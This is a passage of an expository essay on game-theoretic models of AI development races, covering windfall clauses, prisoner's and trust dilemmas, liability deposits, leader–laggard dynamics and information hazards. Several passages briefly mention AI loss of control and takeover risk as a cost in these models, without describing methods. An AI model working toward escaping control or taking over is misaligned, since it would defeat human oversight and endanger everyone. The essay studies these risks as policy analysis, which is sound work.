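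Their aims were mainly to reduce inequality and support people who lose their jobs. Bova and colleagues added the clause to the 2013 model and found that it could also make the race safer. They use two numbers, the share of the prize that the winner must donate and the "donation enmity", which is how bad it is for a developer to see that money go to the chosen causes instead of to itself. Donation enmity runs from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as catastrophe). The clause multiplies e by

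(1 − share donated) ÷ (1 − share donated × donation enmity).

Suppose that e is 1, the winner donates half the prize, and donation enmity is 0.4. The winner values the half it keeps at 0.5 and the donated half at 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, so a safe victory is worth 0.8 to it. The loser gets nothing from the half the winner keeps, but it also values the donations at 0.3. Losing is now worth 37.5 percent as much as winning, which lowers e from 1 to 0.625.

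With two developers, public capabilities and μ = 1, a pledge by the winner to donate half of what it wins lowers the chance of catastrophe from 67 to about 49 percent. Even after the donation, each developer's average payoff, calculated before anyone knows who is stronger, rises from 0.17 to 0.28. If the winner had to donate everything, nobody would have a reason to cut safety, and each developer would average 0.6. In this race, developers would do better with a full pledge than with none as long as donation enmity was below 0.83.

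In a milder race, with e at 0.5 and μ at 2, that limit is about 0.4. Developers stand to gain more from the clause when the race is more dangerous, so they don't need to like the causes it funds as much. Bova and colleagues warn against making races more dangerous for this reason, since negotiations over a clause could fail and leave developers in a more dangerous race without one.

A firm might still prefer to stay out while its rivals sign. Bova and colleagues address this by having the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no firm can benefit from the others' restraint without signing itself. This would also ease O'Keefe and colleagues' worry that investors would move their money to firms that had made no pledge, making a less public-spirited winner more likely.

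The two groups differ on when firms would be willing to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues think firms may become unwilling if they wait, because a firm that can see a windfall coming has more to lose by promising it away. Bova and colleagues find that firms can often agree more easily on a late clause, negotiated once they know one another's capabilities. In the earlier example, the leader had a capability of 0.8, its rival had 0.6, e was 0.5, and the leader chose a safety level of 0.4. If donation enmity is 0.4, a pledge of 71 percent of the prize is enough to let the leader choose full safety. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.71, and the rival's from 0.2 to 0.57.

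That argument holds only if the leader has a close rival. If the leader's capability gap is at least e, it can already be fully safe without the pledge, which would only cost it money, so O'Keefe and colleagues' worry is justified. In a fast takeoff that keeps widening the leader's gap, a late clause could appeal to everyone only briefly.

The choice of causes matters as much as the amount. The formula assumes that winner and loser value the donations equally. If the winner could choose causes it valued as much as keeping the money, while the loser's donation enmity was 0.8, pledging half the prize would lower e only from 1 to 0.9.

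Sharing the prize directly with the loser does more to discourage racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two states that each decide when to deploy a powerful AI system. The loser gets a share of the value if the system works safely. If deployment costs 1 and is safe half the time, a state wants to go first once the AI is worth more than 2. Giving the loser a quarter of the value raises that threshold to 4, and with an even split, a state never gains by going first. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad a catastrophe would be, because each state expects to face the same danger from its rival's system if it waits.

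### Could anyone hold a dominant winner to its pledge?

A pledge changes how developers race only if they think the winner might honour it. In the example with half the prize donated, a winner that keeps its word gets 0.8 and one that breaks it gets 1. If developers think the winner is as likely as not to pay, e falls only to 0.83 and the chance of catastrophe is still 60 percent.

Bova and colleagues call early pledges credible because firms that learn one another's capabilities during the race would rarely want to withdraw. But this reasoning applies to the period before anyone has won, when each firm still benefits from the others' caution. Once the AI exists and has proved safe, the winner has already received the pledge's full safety benefit and has only the payment left to make. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner may gain enough power to disrupt legal proceedings.

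O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a firm with a windfall would by definition be one of the most powerful actors in the world, and might find loopholes, defeat lawsuits, or bribe and threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest protections such as choosing courts with a wide reach and giving the organisations that distribute the money an ownership stake in the firm and access to any AI that would help it in court. They admit that these measures depend on the rule of law surviving, which no contract can ensure.

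An ownership stake is probably the strongest of these, since the transfer can happen before anyone wins. At the end of 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation already held equity and share rights in OpenAI worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Foundation gave out about $41 million in grants that year. Owning part of a company is different from distributing its wealth, but the Foundation does not have to rely on OpenAI to keep a promise after winning.

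Governments can also enforce commitments while developers still need their permission. OpenAI was a large company when it restructured in 2025, but California's attorney general still investigated it for more than a year and won concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

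More recent pledges are small by the model's standards. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company would commit 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund, subject to stockholder approval. Its board could add 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. If every developer pledged 5 percent and donation enmity was 0.4, e would fall from 1 to 0.97. If they pledged 20 percent, it would fall to 0.87. The fund would also be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues want the recipient to be a separate party that can sue. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that Anthropic and OpenAI have yet to settle how their plans to share wealth would work, how transparent they would be and who would choose the beneficiaries.

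Anthropic does not present its fund as a way to slow a race, so judging it as a failed windfall clause would be unfair. But the arithmetic shows how large a pledge would have to be to have much effect on safety.

A winner might also share the prize willingly. A winner with a trillion dollars a year may find half of it almost as good as all of it, and may care about its reputation or about the causes themselves. This is most plausible when the prize is money. Bova and colleagues assume that the winner can share the prize, and they mention economic power as one possible prize. A decisive strategic advantage is harder to divide, because a winner that gave its rivals enough power to enforce the agreement would no longer dominate them. A winning state would also have no court above it. The clause is therefore most credible in a commercial race whose winner remains subject to the law, and least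 credible in the kind of race where e is likely to be highest.

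## Would the prospect of shared ruin stop the racers?

Researchers disagree about whether the prospect of a catastrophe that destroys the winner along with everyone else would stop developers from racing. In October 2026, the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI held a meeting about recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which AI systems build better ones. Some participants called the decision to start this process a prisoner's dilemma, and others rejected that description. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the game theorist Conitzer (2026) argues that whether the description fits depends on how large the risk is and whether two developers' risks add up.

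If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs to stop it, but in a trust dilemma each developer only needs good enough evidence that its rival is holding back.

### When a higher cost makes restraint stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a small model from the research organisation RAND that can become either game. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks. Exactly one country is first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

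Suppose that finishing first is worth 10 and finishing second is worth nothing, and that a country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating rival 20 percent of the time. With a shared loss of 2, the average payoffs are as follows, with country A's listed first.

| Shared cost of 2 | B keeps to baseline | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to baseline** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **A accelerates** | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

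The race is a prisoner's dilemma because each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. Adding a shared loss of 4 turns it into a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

| Shared cost of 4 | B keeps to baseline | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to baseline** | 5, 5 | −2, 4 |
| **A accelerates** | 4, −2 | 1, 1 |

The game changes when the shared cost passes

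(0.5 − the slower country's chance of being first) × (value of being first − value of being second),

which is 0.3 × 10, or 3, in this example.

But joint acceleration remains an equilibrium however large the shared loss is. A country whose rival accelerates suffers that loss whatever it does, and it gains 3 by accelerating too, going from 0 to 3 in the first table and from −2 to 1 in the second. A larger loss helps by reducing how much a country must trust its rival before restraint makes sense. When the loss is above 3, a country should keep to the baseline if it thinks its rival's chance of doing so is more than 3 divided by the loss. That threshold is 75 percent for a loss of 4 and 10 percent for a loss of 30.

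This depends on the assumption that both countries suffer the loss even if the slower one finishes first. If only a winning accelerated project could cause a catastrophe, holding back would prevent it one time in five. Joint restraint would then be stable above a loss of 3.75, and above 15 a country should hold back even if its rival accelerated. Roussel and colleagues get similar thresholds because they assume that a careful winner brings no danger.

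Abraham and colleagues also consider a race of many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn something from ordinary AI until it does. Suppose that accelerating alone earns a country an extra 0.5 in each round without AGI. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving per round, joint restraint needs a shared cost above 7.5 instead of 3. If the chance is 50 percent, a cost above 3.5 is enough. These figures assume that each country sticks to one pace throughout, in which case a quick arrival makes restraint easier because a country that accelerates alone has fewer rounds to collect the extra earnings.

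The model assumes both countries see the same danger, which is probably too optimistic. If one government rates the danger at 2 and the other at 6, the first will accelerate in the one-round game whatever it expects the second to do. If the second knows this, it will accelerate too, so alarm in only one government is not enough to stop the race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, also starts from a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, adding powerful new weapons, repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry worse, but adding existential risk that accumulates can create conditions for cooperation.

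### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman arrive at the trust dilemma through a different argument. They accept two premises of the argument that the United States must race to superintelligence, and ask what else follows from them. The first is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage over every other military. The second is that states know this, act rationally and put their own survival first.

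On these premises, a state that saw its rival close to success would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Katzke and Futerman see three ways an attack might be avoided, none of them promising. The would-be attacker might not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race. The project might stay secret, which they think unlikely given the data centres it would need. Or the would-be attacker might hold back because it expected to win, but the race would then be so close that nobody had time for safety.

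A state that avoided war could still lose control of its AI. A system able to defeat every military could also defeat the state that built it, and the rapid progress that gave the state a decisive lead would leave little time to learn how to control the system. Even a system that stayed under control would give a few people in a company or security agency overwhelming power over their own country, which could end the democracy the race was meant to defend.

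Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman argue, each state would prefer mutual restraint to winning a race. They illustrate this with the following payoffs.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Their own table has the payoffs in the top right and bottom left cells the other way round. Read in the usual order, that would make holding back best whatever the rival did, which is not the game they describe.)

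With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will hold back too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that monitoring of an agreement could be "far from perfect" and still work.

In a less encouraging example from the same paper, the United States is about to build superintelligence and is 90 percent sure that it can control it. If it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it instead. A state that cares only about survival considers domination by a rival as bad as extinction, so it builds, because a 10 percent risk is better than a 20 percent risk. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would not build superintelligence.

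To hold back, such a state must generally be more confident that its rival will hold back than that it would survive its own project. If war, loss of control and a coup at home together cut its chance of survival to 40 percent, it would need to be only slightly more than 40 percent confident in its rival's restraint. The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* therefore works best if the dangers are very large and leaders believe they are.

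Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about monitoring. They accept that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, because civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and inspections would reveal too much. But a project to build superintelligence would need the largest data centres, which other states could see. They acknowledge that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use much less computing power.

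The existence of a race doesn't show that racing is in the racers' interest. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares the racers to cities that each haul a wooden horse through their own gates because rival cities are doing it, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or enemy agents. Grace warned in a 2023 article for TIME that "the winner may be advanced AI itself".

### How likely would catastrophe have to be?

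The August 2026 forum essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, puts a number on the danger needed. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get zero. A safe winner gains some amount, and the loser loses the same amount. If the winner loses control of its AI, both sides suffer a catastrophe. A side that builds alone is sure to win, so building while the rival holds back is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is below

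value of winning ÷ (value of winning + cost of catastrophe).

Below this limit the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a trust dilemma, which the essay calls a stag hunt. The limit is 50 percent if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The essay replies to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence could work only if the chance of catastrophe was "well north of 50%". It notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more. By those estimates, an agreement could hold if they also think a catastrophe would be more than nine times as bad as winning is good.

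A reader replied that winning might be worth far more to a person than this suggests. A leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing could see winning as the difference between dying and living almost forever, which would push the limit back towards 50 percent. The essay's author doubted that most government officials were thinking about life extension, but agreed that the heads of AI companies might be.

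The essay is right that how bad losing is doesn't affect the limit, since a side that expects its rival to hold back has no fear of losing. But it does affect how much each side needs to trust the other. Suppose a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good and has a 20 percent chance of happening. Each side should then hold back if it is more than 44 percent sure that the other will. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, it needs to be more than 62 percent sure.

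This leaves room for an objection from Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the essay also quotes. He expects any arms control around superintelligence to be very unstable in a tight race, because a sudden dash for the finish would be too easy. That could be true even in a trust dilemma, if neither side could be confident enough that the other was keeping its word.

The essay assumes that the first superintelligence settles the outcome, so a second developer adds no danger. Its author told a commenter that the result changes if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe. Suppose again that a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and that each AI carries an equal and independent risk. Above a risk of about 11 percent, holding back is best whatever the rival does. Below 10 percent, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, which leaves only a narrow range for the trust dilemma. Conitzer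 also gets a trust dilemma if the two developers' risks are not cumulative.

### Why the cost of catastrophe can cancel out

*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven on the model by Roussel and colleagues, stresses that a developer that lost control of its AI would suffer just as its rival would. It concludes that a pause can be in a state's own interest. Tan starts from the same fact in a paper revised in May 2026 but concludes that the size of the catastrophe would not deter anyone.

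In Tan's model, the first state to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. Deployment costs the leader an investment, I. With probability s the AI is safe and worth V, and otherwise each state suffers a loss of D. If the follower gets none of the value, the payoffs are

leading: sV − (1 − s)D − I

following: −(1 − s)D.

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − s)D, appears in both. It therefore cancels out when a state compares them, and leading is better whenever V is above

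I ÷ s.

To be worth doing at all, leading must have a payoff above zero. That requires V to be above

(I + (1 − s)D) ÷ s.

Suppose the investment is 1, the chance of safety is 90 percent and each state would lose 100 in a catastrophe. A state would then rather lead than follow once the AI is worth about 1.1, but it gains from deploying only if the AI is worth more than 12.2. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", and it widens as the loss from a catastrophe grows.

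| Cost of catastrophe to each state | Leading beats following above | Deploying is worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 12.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 112.2 |

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a state that refrains from attacking survives. Only striking exposes the state to the damage of war, so greater damage makes a first strike less attractive. In an article for the Lowy Institute, he writes that Washington and Beijing are already in the suicide region. The model doesn't establish this, because doing so would require estimates of V, D and s for actual projects.

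Two of the paper's formulas contain mistakes. Proposition 2 gives a condition for the suicide region to exist, where f is the follower's share of the value:

D > (sV(1 − 2f) − I) ÷ (1 − s).

V should not be there, because the region lies between two thresholds and neither depends on what the AI is currently worth. With f included, the thresholds are I ÷ ((1 − 2f)s) and (I + (1 − s)D) ÷ ((1 − f)s). As long as f is below a half, the first is lower than the second if

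D > fI ÷ ((1 − 2f)(1 − s)).

Any positive D is enough if the follower gets nothing, but D must be above 5 in the example if the follower gets a quarter. When f is zero, the printed condition mistakenly tests whether a particular V is too low for deployment to be worthwhile. Proposition 3 also has a reversed sign, since the first threshold minus the second falls as D rises. Neither mistake affects the cancellation or the finding that the region widens.

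### What if the rival would also wait?

Tan says that the RAND model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas his own describes a race already under way, in which each state assumes its rival will accelerate. The two results are compatible, because in the RAND model too, the prospect of shared ruin stops affecting a state's choice once its rival accelerates.

The harm from a catastrophe cancels out of a state's decision completely only if the state is certain that its rival will deploy. Suppose the AI in Tan's example is worth 5. A state that deploys it gets 4.5 − 10 − 1, or −6.5. A state that waits gets −10 if its rival deploys and zero if its rival also waits. It should therefore wait if it thinks the chance of its rival deploying is below 65 percent. If the harm from a catastrophe were 1,000 instead of 100, it should wait unless that chance is above 96.5 percent. A worse catastrophe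 therefore makes waiting the better choice even when the rival is more likely to deploy.

The older theory of preemption, which Tan draws on, gives a reason why states might come to expect that. Suppose V is rising and each state expects the other to deploy when it reaches 12.2. A state that deployed at 12.1 would then lose only about 0.1, compared with 10 if its rival went first. But the rival can reason the same way and plan to deploy at 12.0. Repeating this reasoning brings deployment forward until V is only 1.1. This is a serious problem for any agreement to wait until AI is valuable enough to justify the risk.

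The reasoning is weaker if states can see each other preparing and respond in time. Fudenberg and Koh, for instance, find that a high enough hazard rules out endless racing between firms that can observe each other. It is also weaker if waiting makes AI safer. In Tan's model, safety improves with research time, but his comparison assumes that the leader's AI and the rival's AI are equally likely to be safe. If a state could instead deploy now with a 90 percent chance of safety, or let its rival deploy later with a 95 percent chance, the expected loss from following would be 5 instead of 10, and leading would be better only if V were above 6.7. This threshold rises with the loss from a catastrophe, so the prospect of a larger loss again deters states from deploying first.

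### Racing to keep a careless rival from winning

The opposite happens when a developer thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Leading then has an extra benefit, equal to the cost of catastrophe times the difference in safety, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The developer prefers leading to following when V is above

(I − D × (own safety − rival's safety)) ÷ own safety.

In the example, if the developer puts its own chance of safety at 90 percent and its rival's at 89, this threshold falls from 1.1 to zero. If it puts its rival's at 80 percent, it would rather deploy an AI with no economic value than let the rival go first, because its expected loss is 11 if it leads and 20 if it follows. If the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000, those expected losses would be 101 and 200. The developers who most fear a catastrophe therefore have the strongest reason to race, provided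 they think they are more careful than their rivals.

Tan sees this reasoning in Amodei's argument that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and in Musk's founding of xAI as a corrective to other companies. Such a belief could be correct, because a more careful developer reduces the danger by going first if a careless rival really is about to deploy. But two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, and at least one of them must be wrong. Both then hurry, and each may end up less safe than it had assumed.

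The premium also affects what might happen after a "warning shot", an AI disaster serious enough to alarm people but not to end the race. Tan expects a warning shot to change little, since a higher estimate of D doesn't move the first threshold, except that developers who think they are safer than their rivals would speed up. But in the RAND model, a higher estimate of the shared harm can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. A warning shot might also persuade developers that their own systems are less safe than they thought. This has a small effect even in Tan's model, where a fall in the chance of safety from 90 to 50 percent raises the first threshold from 1.1 to 2.

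### Making the leader pay

The loss from a catastrophe cancels out because both states bear it, so Tan proposes a penalty for the leader alone. A state or company would have to place money in escrow or in a catastrophe bond before deploying its AI, and would lose the money if the AI was unsafe. In the example, a liability of 100 raises the first threshold from 1.1 to 12.2, and one of 200 raises it to 23.3. At 23.3, the value of the AI is just enough to cover the investment and the expected losses of both states. Tan therefore recommends a liability of twice each side's loss from a catastrophe.

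An ordinary liability claim would be useless after a catastrophe that left nobody to pay or collect. Tan proposes collecting a deposit in advance, which the developer forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a catastrophe follows. His formula instead charges the developer only when the AI is unsafe. Under the forfeiture rule, a deposit of 20 deters uncertified deployment as much as the liability of 200, because the developer is certain to lose the deposit but only 10 percent likely to incur the liability. A smaller deposit could therefore be enough, but only if the certifier can recognise an unsafe system.

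Tan concedes that no company or state could post a deposit of twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and considers liability most useful for disasters that people would survive. A smaller deposit would still raise the threshold somewhat. But a developer that expected to dominate its rivals might consider the deposit worth paying to win, so he wants to combine liability with sharing the prize. The players in his model are also sovereign states, and he doesn't explain what authority could make the United States or China pay.

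## Is a race safer when one developer is far ahead?

In "Racing to the precipice", a lead makes the race safer if capabilities are public. The leader's safety equals the capability gap divided by e, because if it were any more cautious, the second developer would gain by taking fewer precautions and winning. At e = 0.5, a leader that is 0.1 ahead causes a catastrophe 80 percent of the time, and one that is 0.4 ahead does so 20 percent of the time. A leader that is at least 0.5 ahead takes every precaution and never causes one.

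The same rule gives a strange result when two developers tie for first place. The gap is zero, so their safety is zero and catastrophe is certain for any e above zero, even if they barely mind losing to each other. Because even the smallest lead guarantees a win, each keeps giving up a little more safety until neither has any left. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, object that developers do not yet know exactly what it would take to outdo each other.

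When luck affects who wins, a tie is less dangerous and a lead reduces the danger by less. Suppose the chance of winning follows the S-shaped curve that Roussel and colleagues use, with uncertainty at 0.1. Combined with the 2013 payoffs, this gives tied developers a safety level of 2 × uncertainty ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1. At e = 0.5, their safety is 0.4 and the chance of catastrophe is 60 percent, compared with 100 percent under the 2013 rule. A lead of 0.2 lowers the chance from 60 to 51 percent, whereas under the 2013 rule it lowers it from 100 to 60. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, likewise find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads have more effect on who wins.

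A close rival can also push a firm to keep advancing even when there is no final prize. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms earn profits as they advance, and the danger depends only on the more advanced firm's technology. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the percentage gain in profit a firm gets from advancing further never shrinks, and may grow, as its rival advances. A firm whose rival is far behind will therefore stop advancing at least as early as one whose rival is level with it.

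### When the laggard gambles

In the models discussed so far, the developer in second place creates danger only by threatening the leader. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, consider what happens if the second-place developer can act on its own. Two states compete for the advantage that a new technology, such as an AI weapon, would bring. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up a level in each period. At level 3, the technology is safe and certain to work. Before then, a state can wait or deploy what it has, and at level 2 it can also choose a weaker version that it understands better.

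An attempt to deploy can win the race, cause a catastrophe or achieve nothing, in which case the race continues. If both states deploy, the more capable version gets the first chance to end the race. If the two versions are equally capable, a coin toss decides which goes first. The payoffs are the same as in the 2013 model, except that they are all shifted by the same amount.

Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, and each has a 1 percent chance of moving up each period. If the laggard makes an attempt, it has a 3 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the leader uses its weaker version, it has a 13 percent chance of winning and a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If it uses its most powerful version, those chances rise to 14 percent and 11 percent. These numbers are within the range that Stafford and colleagues use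 to illustrate their results.

For a laggard that expects to lose anyway, deploying brings a 3 percent chance of gaining e, the difference in payoff between victory and defeat, and an 11 percent chance of losing 1 − e, the difference between defeat and catastrophe. At e = 0.5, the expected gain is 0.015 and the expected loss is 0.055, so the laggard waits. At e = 0.9, the gain is 0.027 and the loss is 0.011, so it deploys. The expected gain exceeds the expected loss when e is above about 0.79.

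In both cases, the leader deploys its weaker version. Both states would do the same if the laggard caught up. The model's equations then give these chances that the race ends in catastrophe.

| | One state leads | Both are at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **e = 0.5, laggard waits** | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| **e = 0.9, laggard gambles** | 41% | 6.8% |

With e at 0.9, the race is six times as dangerous when one state leads as when the states are tied. The trailing state takes the larger risk because it has no safer way to compete. At level 2, it could choose a version much more likely to win and much less likely to cause a catastrophe.

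In general, whether a gap is more dangerous than a tie depends on e multiplied by the chance that an attempt by the laggard ends the race, in victory or catastrophe. Here that chance is 14 percent. A gap is more dangerous if the product is above a threshold, which is about 0.11 in this example. Below the threshold, the laggard waits and a tie is more dangerous, unless the product is no more than twice the risk of the weaker version, or 0.02 here. In that case, both states can wait for level 3 and there is no danger. Stafford and colleagues prove this pattern for cases where the weaker version is safe enough, the laggard's risk is moderate, and knowledge grows either slowly or quickly enough.

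A laggard therefore gambles only if it is hostile and has some ability. If its attempts won only 1 percent of the time, with the same 11 percent risk, its hostility e would have to be above 0.9. A state that is hopelessly behind usually waits, so one that is behind but still capable is the greater worry. In a version of the model with three states, having one leader and two laggards is safest when either hostility or the laggards' ability is low, and a three-way tie is safest when both are high.

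### Why the leader's caution may not help

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* too, a cautious leader gives the laggard a chance to go first. The leader's weaker version is only as capable as the laggard's best one, so if the leader chooses it, the laggard makes the first attempt half the time.

If the leader waited for level 3 in the example with e at 0.9 while the laggard kept gambling, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 41 to 70 percent, because the laggard would have more time to make attempts. A leader may therefore deploy early partly to end the race before its rival causes a catastrophe.

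The laggard would stop gambling if it were sure the leader would wait, since it would then have about an even chance of reaching level 2 before the leader reached level 3. If the leader keeps deploying its weaker version, that chance is about 5 percent. But the leader can't credibly promise to wait, because once the laggard holds back, the leader does better by deploying.

Making the technology safer can also remove a reason for restraint. Suppose e is 0.3, the other values come from one of Stafford and colleagues' charts, and each state's most powerful version causes a catastrophe 25 percent of the time. Both states then wait while one leads, and the overall chance of catastrophe is about 4 percent, compared with 9 percent if they are level. If research lowers the 25 percent to 15, both states deploy their most powerful versions immediately, and the overall chance rises to 16 percent. Stafford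 and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work until it reduces the danger enough to outweigh this effect.

These figures describe the least dangerous equilibrium when there is more than one, so a real race could be more dangerous. The model also lets a laggard win from behind at any point, which is doubtful late in a fast takeoff. Stafford and colleagues expect that if a large enough lead could settle the race, developers would cut the most corners when the laggard was about to fall out of contention. A fast takeoff might shorten that period, but it would also make it clear to the laggard that its last chance was near.

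### Paying a laggard with knowledge

A leader could instead give the laggard a reason to stay out of the race. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager ask whether states could make a similar bargain over AI.

In their model, two states build up knowledge through research, and the leader starts some number of discoveries ahead. Each discovery is useful in itself and has a small chance of being a breakthrough to transformative AI. A breakthrough ends the race and gives the state that made it a lasting advantage. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that harm both states.

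Under the pact, the laggard stops the research that could lead to the breakthrough. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one of its older discoveries, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the pact, both return to racing. The laggard gives up its chance of winning, but receives useful technology without paying for the research or repeating the leader's accidents. The leader is certain to make the breakthrough first.

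In the main example, a state that does research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the breakthrough. After the breakthrough, the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. The pact works if the gap is two discoveries. If the gap is one, the laggard would rather race because it has a good chance of overtaking. If the gap is three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries because the laggard is unlikely to catch up.

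A smaller prize can make agreement harder. If the loser loses only 1 per period, the pact fails at every gap. The laggard would accept it even when close behind, but the leader has too little to fear from a race to share anything. As the stakes rise, the leader becomes willing to share with a more distant rival, until both would accept the pact over some range of gaps.

This middle range appears when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that even a developer far behind would keep doing research. If the discoveries are worth less, a developer that is far enough behind will stay out of the race, with or without the leader's help. If they are worth too much, a pact is impossible however large the gap is.

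Paying the laggard to stop its research can fail where sharing knowledge with it works. Once the laggard stops, it falls further behind, until the leader no longer needs to pay. The laggard can foresee this and may refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard able to return to the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honor the agreement. Stafford and Trager also find that the pact can survive in some cases where the leader can't detect secret research, and in others where the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered.

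They offer the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union first negotiated a ban on spreading nuclear weapons, and countries without them objected to being permanently excluded. Several of these countries could have built a bomb within a decade, according to a 1958 American intelligence estimate. The final treaty of 1968 promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. The precedent is imperfect because the leading states already had the weapon, and some studies suggest that civilian assistance has helped countries pursue nuclear weapons.

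The AI pact also needs time, because Stafford and Trager's result requires each discovery to have a low chance of ending the race. In the example, the breakthrough takes 25 periods on average if only the leader does research, so the laggard gets many discoveries in return for its restraint. If a fast takeoff had already begun and the next few discoveries were likely to end the race, the leader would have little left to offer.

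### What a wider lead can buy

Governments could try to widen a lead by helping the leader or holding back its rivals. The most direct benefit is more time before a rival catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a laggard six months behind that gets 81 percent of its initial progress from discoveries that spread from the leader. If the leader stopped completely, the laggard would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less to copy as it drew closer. If the laggard had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. Slowing the laggard's own research, or the spread of discoveries to it, would give the leader more time.

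But the leader may not spend that time on safety. In an example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm with a small lead could slow down to a safe pace until its rival caught up. If the rival would then keep racing, Fudenberg and Koh calculate that slowing down is worth 0.340 to the leader and racing on is worth 0.345, so the leader races on. If the rival would also slow down once it caught up, slowing down would lead to a permanently safe outcome. A wider gap makes the leader less willing to wait for the rival to catch up.

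Gan finds that some domestic limits on the leader make it less likely to cause a catastrophe but raise the total chance of one if the laggard keeps racing. These limits slow the leader late in the takeoff, when the laggard can catch up at a high level of capability.

A wider lead helps most if it persuades the laggard to give up. According to Stafford and colleagues, outside powers could make a race between hostile states safer by helping the leader pull further ahead or by helping the laggard catch up. They caution against treating this as general advice and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In their model, more enmity never makes the race safer.

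How the lead is widened therefore matters. If a government cuts off a rival's access to technology, the rival may become more afraid of losing but still be able to deploy something crude. If e rose from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example above, the chance of catastrophe would go from 7 to 41 percent with no change in the lead.

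## Does knowing a rival's strength make the race more dangerous?

A developer can respond to a lead only if it knows the lead exists. In the 2013 model, the race is safest when developers don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because they can't tell when taking risks would benefit them. Armstrong and colleagues called the finding an information hazard, Bostrom's term for a risk that comes from spreading true information.

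The finding attracted attention partly because it goes against earlier work on arms races. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that in models of states that stockpile existing weapons, better information about rivals tends to reduce the risk of war. The finding also matters for how open AI research should be. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) argued that openness about safety methods and goals would plausibly help, but that openness about source code, science and possibly capability could make the race closer around the time advanced AI arrives, and leave the winner unable to take any safety measure that causes delay.

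### Adding luck to the race

Emery-Xu and colleagues tested the finding in a more general model, which appeared online in 2023 and in print in 2024. Two states have the same payoffs and the same random capabilities as in the 2013 model. Each divides its effort between safety and performance, and its performance is its capability minus its safety. The better performer no longer wins for certain. Its chance follows the S-shaped curve that Roussel and colleagues use, with decisiveness in place of 1 divided by their "uncertainty". A state's chance of winning is

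1 ÷ (1 + exp(−decisiveness × its lead in performance)).

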